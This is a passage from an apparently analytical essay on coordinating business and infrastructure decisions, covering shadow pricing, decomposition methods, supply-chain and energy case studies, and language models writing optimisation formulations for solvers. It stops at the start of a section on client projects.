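Suppose a company has two plants that share 10 units of power a day. Plant A earns 20*x* − *x*² from *x* units, and plant B earns 12*y* − *y*² from *y* units, both in thousands of dollars. Each extra unit adds less to a plant's earnings than the one before.

With unlimited power, A would use 10 units and B would use 6, but the company has only 10. If A fills its order first, nothing is left for B and the company earns 100. An equal split earns 75 at A and 35 at B, or 110 in total. The joint optimum gives A 7 units and B 3, and earns 91 + 27 = 118.

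At that split, a little more power would be worth 6 per unit at either plant. If the two values differed, the company could earn more by moving some power to the plant with the higher one. This common value is the shadow price of power. If the company charges both plants 6 per unit on paper, A's program maximises 20*x* − *x*² − 6*x* and finds *x* = 7, while B's program maximises 12*y* − *y*² − 6*y* and finds *y* = 3. Neither program needs information about the other plant.

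The shadow price also helps the company decide whether to buy more power, a choice neither program makes. An eleventh unit would add 5.5 to the company's earnings, slightly less than 6 because power becomes less scarce as the supply grows. The company should buy the unit if it costs less than 5.5.

The coordinator doesn't have to know the right price at the start. Starting from a price of 0, it can add up the plants' requests each round and raise the price by half the amount by which the total exceeds 10 units.

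| Round | Price | A requests | B requests | Excess | Ceiling on joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 136 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 122.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 119.1 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 7.375 | 3.375 | 0.75 | 118.3 |

Each adjustment moves the price half the remaining distance to 6. A bigger adjustment can be worse. If the coordinator moved the price by twice the excess, the price would swing between 0 and 12 for ever, much as Lange feared real markets might.

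The last column gives an upper limit on what any workable plan can earn in total. The coordinator adds up what each plant would earn after paying for the power it requests, plus the value of all 10 available units at the current price. No workable plan can exceed this sum because each plant already earns as much as it can after paying for power at that price, and no workable plan uses more than 10 units.

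This ceiling lets the coordinator stop early. In round 3, cutting both requests by the same proportion gives A about 6.74 units and B 3.26, which earns 117.9. Since the ceiling is 119.1, no other plan could earn more than about 1 per cent above that.

### What the coordinator and the parts exchange

The same method works for any number of parts. Let part *i* earn *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) from *x*ᵢ units of a resource, and let *C* be the total available. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a charge of λ per unit:

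$$g(\lambda)=\lambda C+\sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl[f_i(x_i)-\lambda x_i\bigr]$$

Here *g*(λ) is the ceiling from the table. Each term in the sum involves only one part's decision, so each part can do its own calculation. The coordinator looks for the charge that gives the lowest ceiling.

*Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the coordinator sends quantities and the parts return values. If each plant gets 5 units, A's program reports that another unit would be worth about 10, and B's reports about 2. The coordinator then moves power from B to A and repeats the exchange. If it moves an eighth of the difference between the two values each time, A gets 6 units, then 6.5, then 6.75. Every plan along the way is workable, whereas the plans in the price search use too much power until the search is finished. That could matter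 to a company that has to keep running while its programs work out a plan.

Boyd and colleagues point out that coordinating separate optimisers can be slower, sometimes much slower, than solving the whole problem with one program. Companies may still prefer to coordinate them because each department can keep its own system.

Putting a price on storage space can keep Amazon's orders for many products close to a storage limit. Eisenach and colleagues replayed a year of demand for 250,000 products under 100 artificial limits on storage space. Without a price for space, the ordering network exceeded the limit by an average of 31.4 per cent. With forecast prices, the average fell to 2.4 per cent, and the network's earnings were only about 1.4 per cent lower. A more conventional ordering rule that searched for its own prices exceeded the limit by 5.3 per cent, but because the ordering methods also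 differed, the comparison doesn't show how much better the forecast prices were.

Storage use still exceeded its limit by more than 10 per cent in about one week in ten. This is partly because many of the artificial limits were much tighter than a real retailer would tolerate before building more space. The method is also designed to keep only *expected* use within the limit, so actual use can exceed it in an unlucky week.

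Finding a good price gets harder when the company is also deciding how much capacity to have. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Ready from Day 1*, consider a planner at Amazon who wants to compare many possible limits on incoming goods. Simulating every product's response to every possible price would take too long, so they trained one network to predict the total volume that a series of prices would produce, and another to predict the prices that would produce a chosen volume. A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to predict the response of 500,000.

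The mix of products matters as well as the total, because some products respond to price far more than others. When the mix changed in simulations, networks that accounted for it broke the capacity limits 20 to 51 per cent less than those that didn't. Against real past volumes, the new forecasts had an average error of 11.1 per cent, compared with 13 to 24 per cent for the alternatives. The forecasts predict how a group of programs will respond, but the paper tested control in simulation, with one shared resource. Some plans are also impossible at any price, because changing the price can't recall goods already on their way.

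### When the price is right but the plan is not

The two-plant example works smoothly because returns diminish. Suppose instead that A earns 6 from every unit of power and B earns 4, and that neither can use more than 8. The best plan gives A 8 units and B 2, and earns 56. The shadow price is 4, since any extra power would go to B.

At a price of 4, however, B makes no profit on any amount of power, so its program rates 0, 2 and 8 units equally. B requests 8 units if the price is slightly lower and none if it is slightly higher. The coordinator can therefore find exactly the right price and still not get the right plan.

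The mathematical condition behind this is convexity. A joint problem like this one is convex if the halfway point between any two workable plans is also workable and earns at least as much as their average. In the original example, A earns 84 from 6 units and 96 from 8, an average of 90, but 91 from 7. Boyd and colleagues explain that when the midpoint is always strictly better, as it is here, the parts' own choices settle on the joint optimum as the price settles. With constant returns, the midpoint only equals the average, so this guarantee no longer holds. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no prices will lead a company's divisions, deciding separately, to the company's best plan.

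Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, had already found a way to handle constant returns. The coordinator sends out prices, each part sends back a complete proposal, and the coordinator calculates the best mix of all the proposals received so far. That calculation also sets the prices for the next round.

At a price of 0, A proposes to use 8 units and earn 48, and B proposes to use 8 and earn 32. The coordinator accepts all of A's proposal and a quarter of B's, which uses exactly 10 units and earns 56. The new price is 4, and neither plant can offer anything better at that price, so the process ends. Dantzig and Wolfe proved that their procedure always ends after a finite number of rounds. They also saw it as a rationale for letting a company's division managers make their own proposals. But the managers don't make the final decision, because the coordinator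 has to tell B to use 2 units.

Amazon's planning method uses another remedy, sending each part a suggested quantity along with the price. If B's program were penalised for straying from a suggested quantity of 2, it would choose 2 at a price of 4. Maggiar and Mahoney also allow for systems that can respond only to prices, or only to quantities.

### All-or-nothing projects

Neither remedy is enough when a decision can't be divided. Suppose the company again has 10 units of power and three projects to spend it on. One needs 6 units and earns 60. The other two each need 5 units and earn 45. A project that gets less power than it needs earns nothing.

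The best choice is the two smaller projects, which together use all 10 units of power and earn 90. But the large project earns 10 per unit of power, and the small ones earn 9. Any price low enough to make the small projects worthwhile also makes the large one worthwhile, and all three together need 16 units. At a price between 9 and 10, only the large project goes ahead, and the company earns 60.

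The lowest ceiling that a price can give is 96, at a price of 9. This is what the large project and four fifths of a small one would earn (60 + 36) if part of a project earned a proportional return. A coordinator that relied only on prices would not know whether a plan worth 90 was the best available.

Branch and bound, the method that American grid operators use to choose power stations, can settle the question. The solver splits the problem according to whether the large project goes ahead:

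- Without the large project, both small ones fit, and the company earns 90.
- With it, only 4 units of power are left. The ceiling is still 96, so the solver can't yet discard this branch. It splits again on each small project, finds that neither fits, and is left with 60.

The solver has now proved that 90 is the best result. A good solver would check the projects' sizes first and immediately determine that none fits into 4 units.

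In bad cases, though, each additional project doubles the number of combinations to check, just as each additional power station does for a grid operator. In many practical problems, good ceilings let the solver skip nearly all of these combinations, but this isn't guaranteed, so solvers often stop once the gap between the best solution found and the ceiling is small enough.

Branching can also be combined with the exchange of prices and proposals. SAS's software manual *The Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition Algorithm* describes a method called branch-and-price, which runs Dantzig and Wolfe's procedure inside a branch-and-bound search. The parts may then need several rounds of proposals for every branch. They also have to accept instructions such as "assume this project is cancelled", which an old planning program may be unable to do.

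Large numbers of small decisions cause less trouble than a few large ones. If the company had 100 units of power and ten times as many projects of each kind, it could run all ten large projects and eight of the small ones, using exactly 100 units and earning 960, the same as the ceiling. When projects share a single limit, the plan that reaches the ceiling needs to split at most one project. Dropping that project gives a workable plan, so the best workable plan falls short of the ceiling by no more than one project's earnings. This is a good reason to expect prices to work for half a million products in a warehouse, even though products must be ordered in whole units. It is much less reassuring for a company deciding which of three plants to build, because one plant can account for a large share of total earnings.

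Power stations fall somewhere in between, since some are large compared with the demand they serve. PJM's old software had to repair its plans because the stations' outputs in response to prices did not add up to the total required.

### A supply chain that splits exactly

A chain of warehouses looks harder to divide, because a shop's delivery may be late if the warehouse has run out. Earlier research had mostly treated each location separately and assumed the delivery delay did not depend on order size. In *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem* (1960), Andrew Clark and Herbert Scarf dropped that assumption for chains in which each location orders from the next one up.

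They proved that a planner can find the joint optimum one stage at a time. *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems* (van Houtum, 2006) gives a simpler proof that others developed later. The planner first finds the shop's best target stock as if the warehouse could always deliver. The planner then chooses the warehouse's target by weighing the cost of holding more stock against an "induced penalty", the extra cost to the shop when the warehouse runs short. In a longer chain, the planner repeats this second step for each stage further up. With four stages and 100 possible targets at each, the planner compares 400 options instead of 100 million combinations.

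Suppose a shop sells either 10 or 20 units a week, with equal probability. A unit costs $1 a week to keep in the warehouse or $2 in the shop, and each customer left waiting at the end of the week costs $3. Deliveries take a week to reach the warehouse, which can supply the shop immediately. The shop's best stock target is 20 units, enough for a busy week.

The warehouse's target counts all stock on order, in the warehouse and in the shop, minus anything owed to customers. A target of 40 would always let it fill the shop up to 20. With a target of 30, it would fall 10 units short after every busy week, at an average induced penalty of $7.50 a week. But the higher target adds $10 a week in holding costs, so 30 is better, with a total cost to the chain of $12.50 a week compared with $15. A warehouse manager whose bonus depended on never running out would probably choose 40.

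The exact split depends on several assumptions:

- Each location has only one supplier and one customer location, and deliveries take a fixed time when the supplier has stock.
- Demand is random but follows the same pattern every period, and one period's sales don't affect the next.
- Customers wait when the shop runs out.
- Holding costs and penalties rise in proportion to the number of units, though some other convex costs also work.
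- Placing an order has no fixed cost, and no stage has a limit on its capacity.

Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions. According to van Houtum, the split also works for products assembled from several components, for fixed batch sizes, and for a fixed ordering cost or a capacity limit at the top of the chain only. Federgruen and Zipkin, in *Computational Issues in an Infinite-Horizon, Multiechelon Inventory Model*, found that the calculation gets much easier when the planner plans over an unlimited number of periods.

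But the exact result no longer holds when a warehouse supplies two shops. If one shop sells nothing and the other sells out while the warehouse is empty, the best plan would be to move stock between the shops. The split is exact only if the planner assumes that the shops can send stock back. Van Houtum reports on more than 5,000 test cases for a method based on this assumption. The method did well in many, but in some its cost was more than twice the lower bound on the minimum cost. The true minimum may be above that bound, so the actual loss could be smaller.

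The result also fails with capacity limits or fixed ordering costs at every stage. Most real supply chains have at least one of these complications. In the industrial gas company's supply chain, for example, plants have a maximum output and many customers share the same trucks.

Even when the calculation can be split exactly into a simple one for each stage, somebody has to keep the figures for the whole chain up to date. Setting the warehouse's target, for example, requires knowing how much stock the shop has and what the shop's shortages cost.

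### When the parts see different things

So far, the parts have been able to exchange messages before they act, but sometimes they can't. Suppose engineers at two distant plants want the same result, but each see only their own gauges. They can agree in the morning on how to respond to whatever they see, but then can't speak to each other until the evening.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies how hard it is to work out the best agreement. If each gauge gives one of two readings every hour, an engineer could see 14 different sequences in three hours, including those with only one or two readings. With two possible actions after each sequence, each engineer has 16,384 possible rules, and the pair have about 268 million combinations. A fourth hour raises the number of combinations to about 10^18.

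An engineer working alone with a partial view also has a huge number of possible rules, but can keep a running estimate of the plant's state and choose the best action for each estimate. Two engineers with different readings have no shared estimate, so each one's best response to a reading depends on what the other might be seeing and would do about it.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class NEXP. For problems in this class, even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. No method can solve every case of the planning problem in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The worst case probably takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That expression equals 16 when *n* is 2 and more than 4 billion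 when *n* is 5.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering an enormous grid with patterned tiles that must match their neighbours. Two agents each see one randomly chosen position and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They are sure to avoid a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole grid, and finding such a pattern is known to be NEXP-complete.

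This result concerns finding the exact optimum in the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that a typical business problem is that hard, or that a good but imperfect plan would be hard to find. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies several easier kinds of problem, such as those where one agent's actions don't affect what happens to the other. It also gives two methods that find the best plan in polynomial time for some problems where the agents are trying to reach a particular goal.

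Communication can help a lot if it is good enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that if a channel shares everything each agent sees with all the others, the problem becomes an ordinary centralised one. Goldman and Zilberstein found that allowing only some communication did not improve the worst case for any kind of problem they studied. When messages are slow or costly, the agents also have to plan when to send them.

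The result also gives no advantage to a general agent. Its copies at the two plants face the same problem as two specialist programs if they cannot exchange readings, and specialist programs avoid the problem if they can share all their readings. Human organisations face it too, so an AI system could fall far short of the joint optimum and still do better than the best company.

### Coordination without general intelligence

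A coordinator can find a price, mix proposals or search through branches without understanding gas, power or trucks. For example, a rule that raises the price when requests exceed 10 units takes one line of code. So once the company knows how its decisions affect one another, and those links are well behaved, it can coordinate the specialists without a general agent. Indivisible projects require more computing and missing information requires better communication, but neither necessarily requires general intelligence.

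The condition that the company knows the links is demanding, because a price search doesn't reveal when one is missing. Suppose plant A's waste heat warms the water plant B uses for cooling, so that every unit of power A uses costs B 8, and the programs don't account for this. B earns less, but the amount of power it should buy at any given price doesn't change, so the search still settles on a price of 6. The company gives A 7 units and B 3, and earns 118 − 56 = 62. The joint optimum is now an equal split, which would have earned 70.

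Once somebody has found the link, it is easy to correct for. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that decomposition can provide prices for side effects like this one. If the company charges A an extra 8 for each unit it uses, the same search reaches a power price of 2, and each plant's program chooses 5 units.

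## How much joint decisions have gained in practice

For decades, researchers have compared making decisions jointly with making them separately, using real companies and realistic test cases. Most of the savings they report from joint decisions are between 2 and 20 per cent of the costs each plan covers, but nearly all were calculated with models rather than measured in operation.

### Production and delivery

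*Coordination of production and distribution planning* (Chandra and Fisher, 1994) modelled a plant that makes several products, stores them and sends them by truck to shops. Chandra and Fisher planned each of 132 test cases twice, once with production and truck routing as separate problems and once with both in a single model. The single model cut total operating cost by 3 to 20 per cent. According to Wharton Magazine, the saving grew with the length of the planning period and the number of products and customers.

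Fixed costs probably explain part of this pattern. Suppose a shop needs 10 tonnes of one product on Tuesday and 10 tonnes of another on Thursday. A production team working alone would make the second product on Thursday, because making it early would add $80 in storage costs. But if a truck holds 20 tonnes and each trip costs $300, making both by Tuesday saves a trip and leaves the company $220 better off. A longer plan with more customers has more trips that the company could combine.

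Capacity limits can lower or raise the saving from joint decisions. If a truck holds only 10 tonnes, the shop needs two deliveries whatever the plant does. If the plant can't make both products by Tuesday, the company can't get the saving. But a shortage can also link otherwise unrelated decisions, as it did for the two plants that shared 10 units of power.

The planners in Chandra and Fisher's tests knew every shop's demand in advance. Without that knowledge, real planners would send the wrong goods on some of the combined trips. *A note on coordination of production and distribution planning* later gave a counterexample to one of Chandra and Fisher's key theorems, but the savings may well stand because they come from computer tests, not the theorem.

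There is at least one field case. *An Integrated Production, Distribution, and Inventory Planning System* describes how Agrico Chemical Company put all three functions into one computer system, which saved about $18 million in its first three years. One of the company's vice-presidents expected another $25 million over the following two. This is better evidence than a test case because a real company used the plans. But $18 million could be a large or a small share of Agrico's costs, and a new planning system often brings better data and better planning of each part as well, so joint planning may account for only some of the savings.

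### Sharing data and shortening the wait

Companies can also coordinate by sharing data, without planning together. *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information* (Cachon and Fisher, 2000) modelled one supplier and several identical retailers. Customer demand was random but followed the same pattern throughout, and costs came from holding stock and making customers wait. The paper compared a supplier that saw only the retailers' orders with one that also saw their sales and stock.

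| Change | Average fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Supplier uses the retailers' data | 2.2% |
| Best possible ordering policy | at most 3.4% |
| Lead times cut nearly in half | 21% |
| Batch sizes cut in half | 22% |

A lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving it. The largest saving from shared data in any of the cases was 12.1 per cent.

The second row is the most relevant to superhuman coordination. Cachon and Fisher used simulation to estimate a lower bound on the cost of any workable ordering policy. On average, this bound was only 3.4 per cent below the cost without shared data, and it was never more than 13.8 per cent below. In these cases, a coordinator that can only decide who gets how much and when could not save more than that, however intelligent it was.

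INFORMS's *STUDY* (2000), a press release about the research, suggests why shared data adds so little. A supplier most needs to know a retailer's stock level when it is nearly low enough to reorder, but by then the retailer is about to order anyway. According to the release, this applies to groceries and other products with steady sales, and shared data should be worth more for toys or fashion.

The two large savings come from changing how the goods move, but the model includes only the costs of stock and waiting customers, not the cost of making those changes. A company that halves its lead times may have to pay for faster order processing or more frequent trucks, and it would have to subtract that from the 21 per cent.

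In *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, Cui, Allon and colleagues (2015) studied a large maker of drinks and snacks using two and a half years of weekly records. Adding a retailer's sales data to the company's forecasts of that retailer's orders reduced the mean squared error by 7.1 to 81.1 per cent, depending on the product. The company considered a 10 per cent reduction important and a 30 per cent reduction very significant. Existing theory had predicted no improvement for 10 of the 14 products.

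In the theory, retailers stick to a fixed ordering rule, so a supplier can work backwards from their orders to their sales. In practice, the person placing the orders sometimes departs from the rule for reasons the supplier can't see. Cui and colleagues also found that knowing the retailer's ordering rule helped about as much as knowing its sales. The rule is a small piece of the local knowledge Hayek wrote about, and the researchers learned it by interviewing the planner.

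These gains save less money than they suggest. Buffer stock usually depends on the typical size of a forecast error, not on its square, and an 81 per cent fall in squared error is a fall of about 57 per cent in typical size. If buffer stock accounts for 5 per cent of a company's costs, cutting it by 57 per cent saves less than 3 per cent of the total. A much better forecast can therefore still fit with the modest savings in Cachon and Fisher's model.

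Cui and colleagues also cite figures from GlobalNetXchange, a group of more than 30 trading partners that began to forecast and restock together. Comparing its own results before and after the change, the group reported that inventory costs were 5 to 20 per cent lower and products were on the shelf 2 to 12 per cent more often.

### Renault's parts and the quality of the separate plan

Work from the past two years covers far larger problems. In *Optimizing a Worldwide-Scale Shipper Transportation Planning in a Carmaker Inbound Supply Chain*, Brichet, Parmentier and Schiffer (2025) planned how suppliers should send Renault about 700,000 consignments of parts over six months. The plan specifies which parts go straight to a factory and which travel through a logistics centre in shared trucks or containers.

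They then tried planning in two stages, first the routes between continents and then the routes within each continent. The two-stage plans cost about 2.5 per cent more on average than those from the full joint search. Splitting the problem cancelled the benefit of a good algorithm, as the two-stage plans came out 10.4 per cent above a lower limit on the cost, while a much simpler method that planned the whole network together came out 9.9 per cent above it. The full joint search ran for six hours and the two-stage version for one and a half, so computing time may explain a little of the difference between those two.

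The paper's best-known figure is a much bigger saving: the joint plan costs 23.2 per cent less than a reconstruction of Renault's existing one. Most of that must come from better optimisation rather than from joining the two stages, since a well-optimised two-stage plan would also have been far cheaper than the existing one.

The saving was also calculated on a model. Brichet and colleagues say it would amount to several hundred million euros a year, whereas Renault estimates the benefit in use at about €20 million. Elsewhere they value each percentage point of saving at about €4 million, which would put the potential nearer €93 million, but Renault's estimate would still be only about a fifth of that. Uncertain forecasts and practical constraints reduce the saving. Renault is also introducing the new routes gradually, starting with the most valuable, so the €20 million may grow.

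*End-to-End Supply Chain Planning in the Paper Industry* (Guan, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports a similar-looking number for a model that covers production, the cutting of giant rolls, truck loading and stock. For eight-week plans, its method cut total cost by 24.4 per cent compared with a standard method for solving the same joint problem. The number therefore does not measure the gain from joint planning over separate planning. But the result shows that a company can lose a great deal by solving a joint problem badly, perhaps more than it would lose by planning well in separate departments.

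The only information stock planning needs from the earlier steps is how much of each product will reach each customer each week. The researchers therefore split the problem at that point and passed on only those quantities, which cut the median time to produce a four-week plan from more than five hours to less than one.

A fair test of joint planning compares it with good separate plans. At Praxair, most of the saving disappeared once the simpler method included a rough charge for each delivery. *Designing battery swapping and charging networks for electric freight transport* (2026) compares a joint plan for sites, batteries and trucks with two versions that make the decisions in sequence. In one version, the step that chooses the sites includes an estimate of later battery costs. The other omits this estimate, and the paper describes it as a deliberately limited reference. A company whose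 departments already share rough prices should expect a smaller gain from joint planning than one whose departments don't.

### Gas and electricity

Power grids and gas pipelines are a good test of coupling in infrastructure because they depend on each other. Gas-fired power stations need fuel from the pipelines, and many wells, processing plants and pipeline pumps need electricity.

In an ordinary week, the main problem is timing. Suppose a grid operator plans to get 500 megawatts from gas-fired stations on a cold evening, but by then homes are burning so much gas that the pipeline can supply only enough for 400. If the operator finds out that afternoon, it may have to buy the missing 100 megawatts from an oil-fired station at $300 a megawatt-hour. Power from a coal-fired station would have cost $60, but the station needed to start the night before. A joint schedule, which counts each power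 station's fuel as a demand on the pipeline, would show the shortage in time to start the coal-fired station and save $24,000 an hour.

*Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* (2026) cites several studies that model gas and electricity systems together. They include work by Guerra and colleagues on coordinating the two systems from the day-ahead market to the real-time market, and by Craig and colleagues on the value of coordinating them during the day.

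The gain from joint planning can look larger when only some of the costs are counted. *Optimal Multi-Modal Transportation and Electric Power Flow* (2025) describes a simulation that plans vehicle charging together with the grid. Moving charging away from the peak cuts the cost of the controllable power stations by 28 per cent, from 9.58 to 6.88 in the paper's units. But transport costs stay the same, and the net benefit of the whole system rises by 3.6 per cent, from 31.9 to 33.05. The researchers expect coordination to be worth more at the scale of a full city.

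### The Texas freeze

In February 2021 severe cold reached Texas and nearby states. FERC investigated with NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. According to their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of action for more than two days in the area run by ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator. That was nearly half of the area's highest winter demand. To stop the grid from collapsing, ERCOT cut the supply to customers by as much as 20,000 megawatts. Urgent Communications' *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* says that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days.

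The gas supply had started to fail a week earlier. From 7 February, some wells froze or lost power, and operators shut others before they could freeze, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Less gas then reached processing plants and power stations, and many power stations were also freezing. When storms brought down power lines and ERCOT began its cuts, more gas sites lost electricity, which left power stations with even less fuel. Utility Dive reports that combined gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half.

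The share of the damage that came from this loop is harder to establish. Enverus (2021), in an analysis that the Texas gas industry commissioned, concludes that power cuts made the fall in gas production worse. *Nearly One Year Later*, by the state's oil and gas association (TXOGA), says FERC ranked the loss of power at gas production sites as the third-largest cause of the outages. Both organisations have an interest in blaming the grid. But TXOGA also quotes a finding that 60 per cent of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had already failed, cut their output or been unable to start by 14 February. ERCOT ordered its first power cuts early on the 15th, so they can't have caused those earlier failures.

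Better joint decisions could still have reduced the harm. Suppose an operator cuts off a district that uses 100 megawatts but contains gas sites that fuel 500 megawatts of generation. Once the fuel runs out, the shortage is 400 megawatts larger than before the cut. An operator with a list of those sites could cut off a different district. This requires only a fixed rule and somebody who knows which sites belong on the list, not advanced AI.

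No schedule could have thawed the wells, however. Protecting them and the power stations meant spending money before the winter. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) lists three cold spells in the previous ten years that had already endangered the power supply, in 2011, 2014 and 2018. But none of them had knocked out even half as much generation as the 61,800 megawatts lost across the region in 2021. Enverus adds that ERCOT had based its planning on the winter of 2011 and could have used the colder one of 1989. The companies that would have had to pay for protection were also not the ones that would suffer most from a blackout, and a better forecast doesn't remove that conflict of goals.

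Studies of ordinary weeks leave out the value of avoiding rare disasters. Suppose joint planning of gas and power saves $20 million a year in normal operation and would also prevent a tenth of the damage from a $10 billion freeze. If such a freeze comes once in 20 years, the damage avoided averages $50 million a year, which is more than the everyday saving. If it comes once in 100 years, the average is $10 million. Nobody can estimate that frequency well from a handful of events, so the total value of coordination is much less certain than the savings measured in a scheduling study.

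The two kinds of benefit can also conflict. A joint plan may save money by storing less gas or keeping fewer power stations on standby, but the harm from those smaller reserves won't show until the next freeze.

### Small savings and larger changes

Savings of a few per cent can be well worth having. If a company has sales of $100 million and costs of $95 million, including $10 million for transport, cutting the transport bill by 2.5 per cent raises its profit by 5 per cent. But Renault got its joint plan from a search algorithm that can only plan transport. A superhuman coordinator would have to improve on that plan, and the lower limit on Renault's costs shows that no planner could reduce them by more than about another 8 per cent on the same model. Together with the limit in Cachon and Fisher's study, this is fairly strong evidence that better coordination of existing operations can bring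 only limited gains, at least in these two settings.

Both ceilings assume that the factories, delivery times and contracts stay as they are. Companies have made larger gains by changing them. According to the INFORMS release, the pasta maker Barilla cut its lead time from more than a week to two days, and the Japanese clothing company World can design, make and deliver an item in as little as three weeks. People made these changes without AI, so the examples don't show that a general agent is necessary. But such changes usually involve several departments at once, so a study of two linked functions can miss them.

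For example, suppose the industrial gas company could save $5,000 a month on electricity by running its plant only at night, but would need to lease a bigger tank for $7,000 a month. In a study that covered only production and storage, the change would lose $2,000 a month. But a full tank at dawn would also let the trucks leave before traffic gets heavy, saving another $4,000 a month. Including freight in the study would therefore turn the loss into a gain of $2,000 a month. However, the bigger tank would reduce how much the company could gain from coordinating production and freight day to day.

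How often such opportunities arise in real companies is an open question. Agrico's system covered three functions, but none of these studies combines production, stock and transport with pricing, hiring and investment. GlobalNetXchange's figures are the only ones here for planning between separate companies, and they cover only stock and availability. None of the studies measures savings from joint decisions across a grid, its gas suppliers and the hospitals that depend on both, either in normal operation or in an emergency. Amazon ran a randomized test of stock ordering alone, but none of these studies randomly assigned some operations to joint planning and left others with their existing software.

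## Whether general models can set up problems for specialist solvers

The joint plans for Praxair, Renault and the paper makers came from optimisation models that specialists wrote by hand. A smaller company may not employ anyone who can write such a model, and a larger one may need to have its model revised whenever it signs a contract or leases a tank. If a language model could make those revisions, the company could adapt quickly and keep its solvers.

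Much of the work is formulation, turning a real situation into an objective, decision variables and constraints that a solver can handle. In the usual hybrid, a language model reads a description in ordinary language and writes the formulation as a program that calls the solver. The language model then reads the solver's output and revises the program if something looks wrong. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let language models go through up to five rounds of this. In one case, the first plan put more stock in a company's own storage than would fit. After reading the plan, the language model found and corrected an inequality it had written the wrong way round.

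### An order for 40 pallets

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 10 pallets of bottled water on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. A truck holds 20 pallets and costs $400 a trip. The stockroom has space to keep 5 pallets overnight, at $5 each. The manager asks a language model for the cheapest delivery plan.

The decision variables are the pallets delivered each morning, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the number of truck trips each day, *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the pallets left in the stockroom on Monday night, *s*. The objective is to minimise

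$$400(n_1+n_2)+5s$$

The constraints are:

- *x*₁ = 10 + *s*, because Monday's delivery has to cover Monday's sales and anything kept overnight
- *x*₂ + *s* = 30, for Tuesday's sales
- *x*₁ ≤ 20*n*₁ and *x*₂ ≤ 20*n*₂, with whole numbers of trips
- *s* ≤ 5, for the stockroom
- no quantity can be negative.

At least 25 pallets have to arrive on Tuesday, which takes two trips. The best plan costs $1,200 and uses one trip on Monday and two on Tuesday, with nothing in the stockroom overnight.

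Suppose the language model leaves out the stockroom's capacity limit. The solver returns a plan that sends one full truck each day and keeps 10 pallets overnight, with a reported optimal cost of $850. The program runs without errors and the plan meets every constraint in it, but on Monday evening the shop has no room for five of the pallets. Removing a constraint can never raise the lowest possible cost, so this kind of mistake can make an unworkable plan look cheaper than any workable one.

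*SemOPT* (2026) calls this a semantic error. A syntactic error is easy to notice because it stops the program or leaves the solver with no possible plan, but a semantic error can get past software designed to catch it. *ORSMT* (2026) examined cases where a language model's program did not match its mathematical formulation. ReLoop, an existing checker, had passed 1,090 of the 1,109 cases it judged in which the program allowed decisions that the formulation ruled out.

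A formulation can also rule out the best solution. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a language model had to find the cheapest way to move medicines from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage. Its formulation left out routes between surplus regions, on the assumption that they could only add cost, but some shipments were cheaper through an intermediate region. A plan like this would work, but the company would overpay and might not notice.

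### Word problems and their answer keys

Researchers usually test formulation with sets of word problems. One of the best known is IndustryOR, from ORLM, a project that trained language models on artificial examples. According to *OptSkills* (2026), IndustryOR has 100 practical problems at three levels of difficulty. A formulation counts as correct if the solver's best value matches the answer key.

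Scores have risen quickly. *ORPilot* (2026) cites 37 per cent for OptiMUS, an earlier system that uses the language model GPT-4o to formulate a problem, write the code and debug it in separate steps. The ORPilot tool scored 46 per cent with GPT-4o and 75 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing the tool therefore added 9 points and replacing the language model added 29, although ORPilot's scores come from its own developer.

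Scores are also much lower on harder problems. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists a best score of 97.3 per cent on NL4Opt, a set of simple problems, and 31.1 per cent on RetailOpt-190, where several constraints limit the plan at once.

However, many of the answer keys are wrong. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) found errors in 54 per cent of IndustryOR. Some problems left out a necessary limit, some had numbers that made them unsolvable, and some had the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues judged that half of the set needed correction or clarification. Academics and doctoral students reviewed IndustryOR and two similar sets four times over a month. One fairly small language model scored between 40 and 60 per cent on the original sets and between 70 and 90 per cent on the corrected ones.

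Correcting a benchmark is a matter of judgement. GPT-5 scored 83 per cent on the first attempt at Zhang and colleagues' version of IndustryOR, but only 67 to 70 per cent on three versions that other groups corrected. The other versions may still contain errors, or Zhang and colleagues may have made some questions easier by making them clearer. The gap of about 15 points is larger than many of the differences between rival systems.

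Matching the answer doesn't prove that the formulation is right. If the shop's stockroom had space for 12 pallets, a formulation that left out the limit would still give the correct cost. Zhang and colleagues had experts inspect the formulations behind 30 of their own system's matching answers, and all 30 were correct. That is fairly reassuring, since if one in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only about 4 per cent of the time.

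### Projects that clients paid for

A word problem contains all the facts needed to solve it. A company's files usually don't, and nobody has marked which facts matter.

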